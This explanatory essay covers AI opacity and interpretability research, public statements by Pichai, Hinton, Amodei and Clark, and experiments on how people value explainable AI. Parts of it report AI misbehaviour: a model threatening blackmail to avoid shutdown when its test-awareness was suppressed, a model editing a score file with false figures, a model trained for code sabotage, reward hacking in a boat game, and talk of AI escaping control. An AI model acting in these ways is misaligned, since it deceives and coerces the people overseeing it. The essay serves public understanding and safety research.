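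Digi24's *Un clip video din 2023 despre cum un model IA al Google*, also from Romania, gave the clip's age in the headline. It described social media users as sharply divided, with some taking Pichai's remark, which was about opacity, as proof that AI was becoming uncontrollable, and others complaining that people had taken it out of context. Nobody knows how many viewers shared the first reaction, since people who post about a clip are not a representative sample of those who watch it.

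### Did the comparison with the human mind dodge the question?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, called Pichai's reply about the human mind a "rhetorical sleight of hand", according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023). Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it doesn't understand, and companies do not release humans into society. Bender argued that the comparison invites viewers to think of Bard as something like a person, whose behaviour they have to live with or patiently improve. She said Google was either avoiding responsibility for its product or making it look more independent and capable than it was. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious properties also makes the technology harder to regulate.

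Google stood to gain from looking both candid and impressive. *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google's PR offensive to highlight Bard's flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023) presented the interview as part of a publicity campaign by a company worried about its rivals.

Mitchell instead argued that Google was choosing not to know what was in its training data and had an incentive to stay ignorant. That ignorance is easier to fix than the opacity of the model itself. Nobody in 2023 could explain a translation from PaLM's weights, but anyone with access to the training text could search it for Bengali, as Briakou and colleagues did. By counting the Bengali text, Google could have answered part of what the programme presented as a mystery. *Oversight of AI* (Mitchell, 2024), her later written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, lists the relationship between a model's inputs and its outputs first among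 the gaps in the industry's approach.

Pichai's admission is still true. He said that developers could not fully explain their models' answers, but that they had some ideas and were making progress. All of this still held when Anthropic's researchers examined Claude two years later. Bender objects to the comparison and the air of mystery, and a reader can accept both objections while still believing Pichai that developers cannot fully explain their models. The public would have been worse informed if Google had kept quiet about this gap.

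The comparison with the mind also has some merit. People rely on doctors and drivers whose reasoning nobody can inspect, and experiments suggest that people overrate how well they understand human decisions. But a doctor who makes a reckless decision can lose the right to practise. A chatbot can't be held responsible in that way, so the responsibility falls on the company that released it, which is what Pelley was asking about. A more relevant answer from Pichai would have been that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard for further testing, as Pelley had reported less than two minutes earlier. That would have let viewers judge whether Google was doing enough, which the remark about the mind did not.

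### Geoffrey Hinton's answer, October 2023

Six months later Pelley put a similar question to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks. Hinton had recently left Google. According to U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023), he had decided earlier that year to warn the public about the threat to human existence from rapid progress in language models.

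In CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Hinton said that researchers have a rough idea of what a neural network is doing, but that once it gets complicated they don't know what is going on "any more than we know what's going on in your brain". When Pelley objected that people had designed it, Hinton replied, "What we did was we designed the learning algorithm," and compared this to designing the principle of evolution. He said that when the algorithm works through data, it produces complicated networks that are good at things, but "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things".

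This is the distinction between the training procedure and the weights it produces. A biologist can understand natural selection thoroughly and still have to dissect an eye to learn how it works. A viewer who believed that programmers write a chatbot's replies would have learned from Hinton why its makers can't explain them. The same viewer could have concluded from the April programme that the software had begun to act on its own.

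Hinton also compared AI to the brain, but Bender's objection applies much less to him because he used the comparison to show how much researchers don't know, while Pichai used the mind to answer a question about releasing a product. She might have objected to Hinton's comparison with evolution, though. Nobody chooses what evolution selects for, but companies choose the training text, the goal and when to release the model. The comparison explains why a model is opaque, but it makes the people who build it look less responsible than they are.

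Hinton was also not always careful. He said that AI systems have experiences "in the same sense as people do", which many researchers would dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, annotated the interview line by line in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* He judged Hinton wrong about some of the science but right about what is at stake.

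Hinton also went much further than Pichai in describing danger. Straight after the exchange about evolution, Pelley asked about systems that write and run their own code, and Hinton said this was one way they might escape control. Later he said that AI might take over from humanity, though he was not saying it would. Viewers heard this judgement about the future within a few minutes of his claim about opacity, which rested on how developers train these models.

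## Two founders of Anthropic tell the public its alarm is justified, 2025

Pichai and Hinton had told television viewers that developers don't fully understand their own models. In 2025 two founders of Anthropic, both formerly of OpenAI, went further and told people they were right to worry about this lack of understanding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, did so in an essay published in April, and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, in a speech published in October.

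In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that people outside the field are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers don't understand how their AI creations work. He said they were right to be concerned, because this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Like Hinton, he said it arises because developers set the conditions for a model's growth, as a gardener does for a plant, and don't design what grows. He proposed developing a reliable way to look inside models before they become too powerful.

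### From opacity to particular dangers

Amodei argues that many of the risks people associate with AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". His main example is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend. Nobody designs a model's internal mechanisms, so training could produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers can't find such a tendency by reading the weights, so they have to look for it in the model's behaviour. But a deceptive model might behave well whenever someone was checking. Amodei compares this kind of testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

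Opacity also makes the danger hard to prove. In April 2025 Amodei admitted that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by a model in real-world conditions, only theoretical arguments that some people found "thoroughly compelling and others laughably unconvincing". He sympathised with both reactions. Real cases of misbehaviour have since accumulated. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post about Anthropic's interpretability team, mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

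His second example is misuse. Companies train models to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. Developers can find a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could see how a model stores dangerous knowledge, Amodei argues, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. He adds that not understanding how models work keeps AI out of some jobs, such as mortgage decisions that the law requires lenders to explain, and makes it harder to judge whether an AI system is sentient.

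The argument is strongest for misalignment, because a hidden aim is a fault that outside testing could miss. It is weaker for misuse, since criminals also misuse technologies that engineers understand completely. It has little to do with the worries Americans report most often in polls, such as job loss and dependence on AI. Interpretability might even make job losses worse. If lenders can't use AI for mortgage decisions because nobody can explain its reasoning, being able to explain it would remove one protection for the jobs of the people who now make those decisions.

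### Aspirin, steam engines and the word "unprecedented"

Taken literally, the claim that such ignorance is unprecedented is wrong. Companies sold aspirin for 72 years before Vane explained how it works. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about exactly how they work. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter essay from October 2026, cites steam engines, which people built and ran long before anyone understood the underlying physics. The effort to explain them led to thermodynamics. In a footnote, Amodei himself lists economies, snowflakes and the human brain as systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

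Models differ from medicines in ways that support his concern. A tablet has a limited set of effects, and its composition stays the same for decades, so doctors' experience with it accumulates. A language model accepts any instruction a user can type, and its maker may replace it within months. At a 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said developers can't truly know what models are capable of "until they're deployed to a million people".

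A drug also can't behave differently because it is in a clinical trial. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did. When researchers suppressed its internal patterns linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional", it threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on its having registered the scenario as a test. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, provided that trials show they are safe and effective, but trials are less dependable for a product that can detect them.

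Other differences make models easier to understand than medicines. Researchers can read every number in a model, change any of them and run the same input again, which no biologist can do with a living patient. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) similarly answers people who think neural networks are too complex to explain, arguing that models are closed systems that people built and that biologists are undaunted by harder ones. Amodei's case therefore depends less on whether the ignorance is new than on whether there is time to end it. Understanding can take a long time, as it did with steam engines, which were in practical use for more than a century before thermodynamics.

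### A brain scan by 2027

Amodei wants the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, which would be likely to reveal deception, power-seeking, vulnerability to jailbreaks and other faults before a company releases a model. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable scan, even for very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He described the situation as a race, and by his own dates the full scan would probably come too late.

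Amodei reported some encouraging results. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools, though this doesn't show that they needed them. Researchers had also found more than 30 million "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found at most about 3%.

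Dario Amodei asked other AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to put more money into interpretability, and warned them that Anthropic would try to turn its own research into a commercial advantage. He also asked scientists, especially neuroscientists, to join the field. He wanted governments to require companies to publish their safety practices and to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. He opposed making scans of models compulsory, because the methods were too immature for a law to say what companies should do. He argued that democracies could use some of a one- or two-year lead over China to understand their models before building more powerful ones.

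Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work. But he did not propose that companies stop building the systems until they understood them, and the pause he did contemplate depended on staying ahead of China. Calls from within the industry for a slowdown grew louder in 2026.

### How far interpretability had come by late 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for listing words that a model is disposed to use but has not written. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the method finds the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then check which patterns are active at each stage as the model processes a text, and list the corresponding words.

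The researchers used these patterns to repeat the kind of swap that had changed an answer from Austin to Sacramento. They asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replaced the active pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. When they removed the most active of these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

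Anthropic has used the method to look for misbehaviour. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file that held the score instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it entered the false figures, though anyone who looked at the file could have caught this without the method. A more impressive result came from a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to sabotage code. Patterns for "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" were active even when it handled ordinary requests and its output looked normal. An unmodified model showed nothing similar. But the researchers already knew which model had been trained this way, so this was easier than finding an unknown fault.

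The company says the method detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that the patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

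In October, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, made the more radical claim that neural networks had looked incomprehensible largely because researchers had used poor tools and looked for the wrong things. A well-known example was a neuron in an image-recognition model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which cats' faces and car fronts share.

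Cammarata had helped to create the older picture. In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The sampling error is about four points either way, which is tiny beside the change from 1.7%. The more serious doubt is what counts as one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Nanda's objection that Cammarata defines it too loosely and that the work is "not a significant update to the big picture". Cammarata calls his conclusion a working hypothesis, and the technical paper had yet to appear when he published it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea that researchers can make sense of models. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition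 or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

Anthropic's team had scaled back its main aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that supervising models by reading what they write is becoming less dependable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without doing so, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

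### Can it deliver?

Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, conceded in August 2025 that he had no safety success story for interpretability. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely flattering towards its users. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions, without help from interpretability. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to fail eventually.

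The evidence from 2026 weakens his objection but doesn't remove it. The blackmail experiment revealed something that watching the model's behaviour could not have shown. But in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that the assumption that understanding models makes them safer remains largely untested. They cite a study in which AI agents investigating other models did not clearly do better with tools for reading a model's internal state than by testing its behaviour.

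The most worrying possibility they raise is false confidence. Researchers might examine 30% of a model's computation, find no mechanism for deception and declare the model safe, when the mechanism could be in the other 70%. Nanda made a similar objection to Cammarata's results, saying that a neuron that detects pointed objects might also play a part in something harmful when it fires together with another neuron. Even careful explanations can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained how small networks perform a kind of abstract algebra, a second team showed that this explanation was incomplete, and a third showed that both teams' explanations were. Those networks were far smaller and simpler than a commercial chatbot.

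Another obstacle is the amount of computing required. One of the more detailed methods can take thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with nine billion weights, and the leading models are much larger. Capable models might also learn to arrange their computations in ways that resist inspection, so improving the scans could make models better at evading them.

Barez and colleagues reply that partial understanding is still worth having if researchers say exactly how much they examined and combine it with other safeguards. They expect interpretability to remain indispensable in the near term because it can catch failures that behavioural tests miss. Some models with deliberately planted bad behaviour pass standard tests, but researchers have detected the behaviour from the models' internal activity. This role is more modest than the brain scan of AI models that Amodei described.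 At the end of 2026, researchers could detect some problems inside models, but nobody had shown that they could reliably detect most.

### Clark's mysterious creature

Clark spoke to AI specialists at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) begins with a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom and turns on the light to find a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and accused unnamed people of spending huge sums to persuade the public that it is just a tool.

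Many people would take "creature" to mean something alive, but Clark wrote in an introduction to the published version that his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. He finds it frightening that something "fiendishly complex" is happening inside models that developers can neither fully explain nor predict. His best example, though, involves only unpredictability. In 2016 he and Amodei wrote about an AI agent trained to play a boat-racing game for points. It learned to score by circling over the same target, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. This happened because its designers had rewarded points when they wanted it to race, which people could work out without seeing inside the agent.

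Clark said that he too was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to contribute code to the tools that would train their successors. He also said that people in the field should be more honest about their feelings. In the same speech he called himself an optimist about both the pace of progress and the chances of aligning AI.

He advised spending less time persuading the public of particular disasters and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He told a story about a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher from Detroit, who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. The teacher honked and screamed but knew that it was a robot car and that nothing would help. The nightmare closely matches what people tell pollsters. It is about having no say over a machine rather than how the machine works.

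Clark then urged people anxious about jobs to force companies like his own to share economic data, and people anxious about children's safety or misaligned AI to force them to monitor and publish information about those problems. These demands address worries that people actually have, which Amodei's essay mostly did not. But publishing data on job losses doesn't give workers the power to prevent them. Clark said the rest of the world deserved "a vote" on AI, but didn't explain how it would get one. He also spent most of the speech trying to persuade, despite his own advice.

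### The accusation of fear-mongering

On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published the speech, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X to a post in which Clark had used the "mysterious creature" line. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company or industry gets regulation to work to its own advantage. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups. The implied argument is that frightened voters demand rules, and that a rich company can afford to comply with them while its small competitors can't.

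Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that Anthropic preferred a single national standard but had supported SB 53, a California law, because Congress was moving too slowly. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that startups were among Anthropic's most important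 customers, so harming them would make no sense.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 burdens startups, but it leaves open whether Anthropic benefits from the law. The company already published its safety policy, so the law required little change from it while imposing the same practice on its large competitors. Anthropic could also gain from the chip export controls that Amodei had recommended, because they hold back Chinese rivals. It faced a similar accusation in July 2026 over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict such models, and Anthropic did not sign. Amodei denied that he was trying to protect his business and said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight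 AI ban* (2026).

### Evidence of sincerity

A warning alone is weak evidence of a founder's motive, because a frightened founder and a calculating one would both give it. A founder can also believe a warning and profit from it. To judge sincerity, an observer needs evidence that is much more likely if the founder believes the warning than if the founder is only using it for gain.

Clark and Amodei wrote about the boat in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, and by Clark's account Amodei called it an explanation of "the safety problem". These early statements are useful evidence because the two did not yet have a company to protect. They did not invent the concern to influence the laws of 2025, though they could still be exaggerating it.

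Amodei also made points that weakened his own case. He wrote that there was no solid real-world evidence of AI deception, and he advised governments against making "brain scans" of AI models compulsory. Someone who only wanted to spread fear would have had little reason to do either.

Decisions that lose money are harder to fake than statements. Asked at the Council on Foreign Relations whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, Amodei said that it had funded interpretability research for about four years when the work had no commercial value. He also said that it delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure about safety. These are his own accounts, and the delay may have had other causes. A loss imposed by others is better evidence. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to give up limits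 on how the military could use its models. Amodei told CBS that crossing those "red lines" would be contrary to American values, as Fortune (2026) reported. He did not oppose military AI in general, and the day before, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) had written of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. The company stood to lose business that included a contract worth up to $200 million. The episode shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but it is weaker evidence that the founders sincerely fear the models themselves, because the dispute was about what people do with AI.

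Internal messages from the time of the warnings would be more decisive evidence, because they could show whether the founders talked about the danger the same way in private. So would support for a rule that, unlike SB 53, would burden Anthropic more than its competitors, such as a limit on its most powerful models when rivals were behind.

Potts and most of the researchers behind *Understanding AI from the Inside* work outside Anthropic, and they agree that nobody fully understands these models. The public can therefore believe the founders on this point without trusting their motives. Motives matter more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive or which laws would make it safer.

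### Reassurance

Amodei also tried to reassure people. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he predicted that AI would eventually do everything people can do, in every industry. When the interviewer said this was not an optimistic picture, Amodei pointed out that human chess champions were still celebrities almost thirty years after a computer beat the world champion, and said, "I am actually not that pessimistic." The comparison suggests that people can go on enjoying an activity that machines do better, but it is less comforting to someone worried about wages, because very few people earn a living from chess.

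Amodei's October reply to the administration's criticism was far more upbeat than his April essay. He wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and praised Vice President JD Vance's view that AI would probably both help and hurt. He mentioned opacity only when answering a complaint that Claude was politically biased. Models learn "in ways that are not yet well-understood", he wrote, and developers never fully control what they produce. He had cited this ignorance in April as a reason for alarm, but now he used it to explain why no company's model could be perfectly balanced. Both uses are accurate, but in the second he was asking the public to tolerate a fault because nobody fully understands its cause, much as Pichai did in his remark about the human mind.

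Cammarata offered a different kind of reassurance by suggesting that the models may not be so opaque. If he is right, Amodei's remedy is closer than it seemed, though a model that people can understand could still do harm.

Others reject the idea that people need to see inside AI to stay in charge of it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by academics with no AI company to promote, describes AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". It argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs, whereas Amodei thinks a breakthrough in interpretability may be essential. The two sides disagree largely about how far ordinary testing and supervision can be trusted. People controlled steam engines and aspirin well enough without a theory of either. The blackmail experiment is the strongest reason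 to doubt that this will work for AI.

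## Experiments on whether people mind an AI that nobody can explain

Amodei wrote that people are right to be alarmed when they learn how little developers understand their models. Hardly anyone who answered Pew's open-ended question gave this lack of understanding as a reason for worry, perhaps because few had heard of it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by telling people whether an AI system is explainable and then asking what they think of the system.

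People can use an AI system without understanding it, as most do with their phones, even when its makers understand it well. Most of the experiments concern the user's own understanding, so they provide only indirect evidence about what happens when an expert admits to not understanding a system.

### How much explanation people give up for accuracy

In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger, Luo and colleagues reported seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. They collected the data between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. They told participants that an AI is explainable if someone can explain its decisions in non-technical terms. In the first five studies, participants rated how important explainability was for various uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

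| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | 170, US | Rate up to 20 uses of AI | Median 4 |
| 1B | 258, US, representative | Same, with "understandable" for "explainable" | Mean 3.70 |
| 1C | 246, UK, representative | Same as 1B | Mean 3.68 |
| 2 | 84, US | Rate five uses, with stakes and scarcity varied | High stakes add 0.85, scarcity adds 0.49 |
| 3A | 261, US, representative | Rate AI systems that are 60% to 90% accurate | Mean at least 3.72 at every level |
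| 3B | 112, US | Trade explanation against accuracy | −0.36 (0 is indifference, negative favours accuracy) |
| 3C | 1,344, US, representative | Same, with each person seeing one level of stakes and scarcity | −0.32 |

People cared about explanations much more for some uses than for others. The median rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases, 3 for one that reports political news and 2 for one that organises pictures. It made no clear difference whether the AI took the decision or only advised a person.

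Uses such as parole and photo sorting differ in many ways, so Study 2 kept the use the same and varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources. For example, an AI might allocate vaccines against a mild or deadly flu, from a plentiful or short supply. Explanations mattered more to participants when stakes were high and when resources were scarce, but the effects were modest, at 0.33 and 0.19 of a standard deviation, respectively.

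One reason to want an explanation is to find out who is responsible. Nussberger and colleagues describe a system for distributing Covid-19 vaccines that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", which turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

In the last two studies, participants had to choose by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and they leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations most. In the larger study, though, these shifts were tiny (0.06 and 0.03 of a standard deviation).

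This preference for accuracy seems modest. Judging by the spread of the answers, the average position was no more than about a quarter of the way from the middle of the slider to the accurate end. If each gain in accuracy meant an equal loss of explanation, people gave up between half and five-eighths of the explanation. The choice also favored accuracy, because an AI that is never accurate is useless however well people understand it. The researchers acknowledge that they may have made accuracy more attractive by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

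The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls it "intellectual debt" when people rely on answers they can't yet explain, as doctors did when they prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Nussberger and colleagues worry that people accept this debt most readily where an unforeseen fault would do the most damage. But they asked participants how important explanations were and which AI they preferred, not whether an unexplainable AI frightened them.

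### Other ways of asking

People's answers depend heavily on how researchers pose the choice. In early 2019 two citizens' juries in the UK, with 18 members each, spent five days weighing three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that the jurors favoured accuracy in health care because wrong decisions can harm people and accuracy could make services more efficient. Outside health care they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* found that 86% to 92% of the jurors (31 to 33 of 36) chose accuracy in the health scenarios.

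The same article contrasts this with a German survey about AI that diagnoses skin cancer, in which explainability accounted for 26.6% of people's preferences and accuracy for 20.6%. In such surveys, people choose between imaginary products, and researchers calculate how much each feature influenced their choices. A feature has little influence if the products hardly differ in it, so accuracy can rank low when every product is reasonably accurate, whereas the jurors had to trade accuracy against explainability.

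The German survey also asked about something close to opacity in the experts' sense, and 41.6% of respondents said they would not rely on an AI system if neither the doctor nor the patient could trace how it reached its decisions. Some people therefore do object to opacity itself. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) describes the same reasoning, that nobody should trust what they can't question. People who reason this way trust a system more when human specialists can check its output.

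The closest evidence since ChatGPT's release comes from medicine. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). The patients, who were not a random sample, preferred explainable AI and wanted physicians to lead the decisions. For *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 28 experiments published since 2021 in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between hypothetical versions of a health technology. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of the 30 applications.

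These results are broadly consistent with Nussberger and colleagues' finding that people want explanations but usually put performance first in medicine, although they don't come from repeats of the slider experiment. Medical AI usually does one job whose results somebody can eventually check. A chatbot that answers any question is harder to judge by its accuracy, so it is uncertain whether people would also put performance ahead of explanations when using one.

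### Why doctors seem easier to understand

When asked about releasing an opaque chatbot, Pichai said that nobody fully understands the human mind either. But most people don't see other humans as opaque, even when they should. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) ran five experiments with 2,699 people and found that people overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions.

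Cadario (2020), a poster about an earlier version of the research, gives the figures. In the first experiment, some participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a doctor examines skin scans for cancer. Others rated their understanding of an algorithm that does the same job. Then everyone tried to write down the steps and rated their understanding again.

| How well people felt they understood | Before explaining | After explaining |
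| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor | 5.08 | 4.52 |
| The algorithm | 3.99 | 3.83 |

Trying to explain the doctor's method lowered people's confidence in their understanding more than trying to explain the algorithm's did, which suggests that they had been overconfident about the doctor. The gap in confidence between the two narrowed from 1.09 points to 0.69. Cadario told Healthcare IT News that when the researchers tested people's knowledge, people understood both equally well.

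The likely explanation is that people use themselves as a model for how others think. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* argues that we project our own way of thinking onto others, and more easily onto humans than onto algorithms. A patient can imagine looking at a mole and deciding that it seems suspicious, but can't picture what the software does in the same way, though a doctor's judgement may be just as hard to trace.

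The researchers then tried to improve people's understanding by showing some participants a diagram of the procedure. In one version, a machine-learning algorithm compares a photograph of the patient's mole with a library of moles known to be harmless or cancerous, and gives a risk rating. In one experiment, the diagram raised people's sense of understanding the algorithm from 4.20 to 5.71, almost as high as for the doctor. Without the diagram, people were 0.57 points less willing to use the algorithm than the doctor, and with it the difference was 0.01. In a second experiment, the difference in willingness fell from 1.08 to 0.58, so people still preferred the doctor.

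The team also tested the idea with Google advertisements for a real skin cancer app. Over five days, 3.29% of people who saw a plain advertisement clicked on it, compared with 6.36% of those who saw one saying that the app checks how similar a mole is to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Clicking doesn't show that people would trust the app's diagnosis, but it is evidence of what they do, not just what they say.

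A diagram like this outlines what the algorithm does but doesn't explain why it called a particular mole dangerous. People became more willing to use the algorithm because they felt they understood it. Manyika's "peanut butter and jelly" example on *60 Minutes* may have worked similarly for a chatbot. If so, a short, accurate account of training could reduce the discomfort people feel when experts admit they don't understand a model, without making the model any safer.

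### When mystery attracts

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, a later paper by Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), found in seven studies that people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. This does not fit the simple view that people mistrust what they don't understand, although the findings above do. Most people expect the reverse of what the seven studies found. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the ones who know more about AI.

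In one study, a representative sample of 1,006 Americans took a 25-question test about AI, then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do things such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. For each extra correct answer, a person's preference for AI was 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale, or one point lower for ten more correct answers.

The lower scorers were also more likely to agree that AI "seems magical" or "seems like wizardry". The researchers suggest that someone who doesn't know how a model works may think it needs a sense of humour to write a joke, and be amazed that a machine has one, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. In this study, the sense of magic accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between knowledge and willingness, so other causes must matter too. In another study, where the link was weaker,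 the sense of magic and the awe that came with it accounted for at least half of it.

The last study tested this explanation by changing the tasks. Some participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. Others considered more mechanical tasks in the same fields, such as checking facts and sources. People who knew less about AI were again keener on using it for the tasks that seem to need human qualities, but the pattern reversed for the mechanical ones.

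The people who knew least about AI were the most willing to use it, although one might guess from Slovic's work on unfamiliar hazards that they would be the most reluctant. But in a study of 1,000 people, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI were more afraid that it would turn against humans, make them obsolete or cost them their humanity. They also thought AI was less capable. Amazement seems to have drawn them to AI products in spite of their fear.

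Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI but did not try to change it, so something else about the people who scored low could explain their enthusiasm. Their comparison of 27 countries is even weaker evidence, because it judges a country's knowledge partly by how many people have AI-related jobs and how active its programmers are, which are poor measures of what the general public knows.

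The strength of the effect for chatbots is also in doubt. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the study that asked 401 people which AI tools they had used in the past six months. For image generators, health apps and other tools that most people had never tried, people who scored one standard deviation higher had about a third lower odds of having used them. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 6% lower, which could easily be due to chance, although the link became clearer when the analysis adjusted for a different set of traits. Another of the original studies did find the effect for chatbots, among 234 students who were asked whether they would let one help with their written assignments.

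Surveys that ask people to rate their own knowledge give conflicting results. Among the hospital patients, 79.7% of those who called themselves AI experts favoured hospitals that use AI, compared with 46.2% of those who said they knew nothing about it. But HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* describes a survey of 1,762 Americans in which those who considered themselves best informed tended to mistrust diagnoses made with AI. People judge their own knowledge badly, so the tests that Tully and colleagues used are better evidence.

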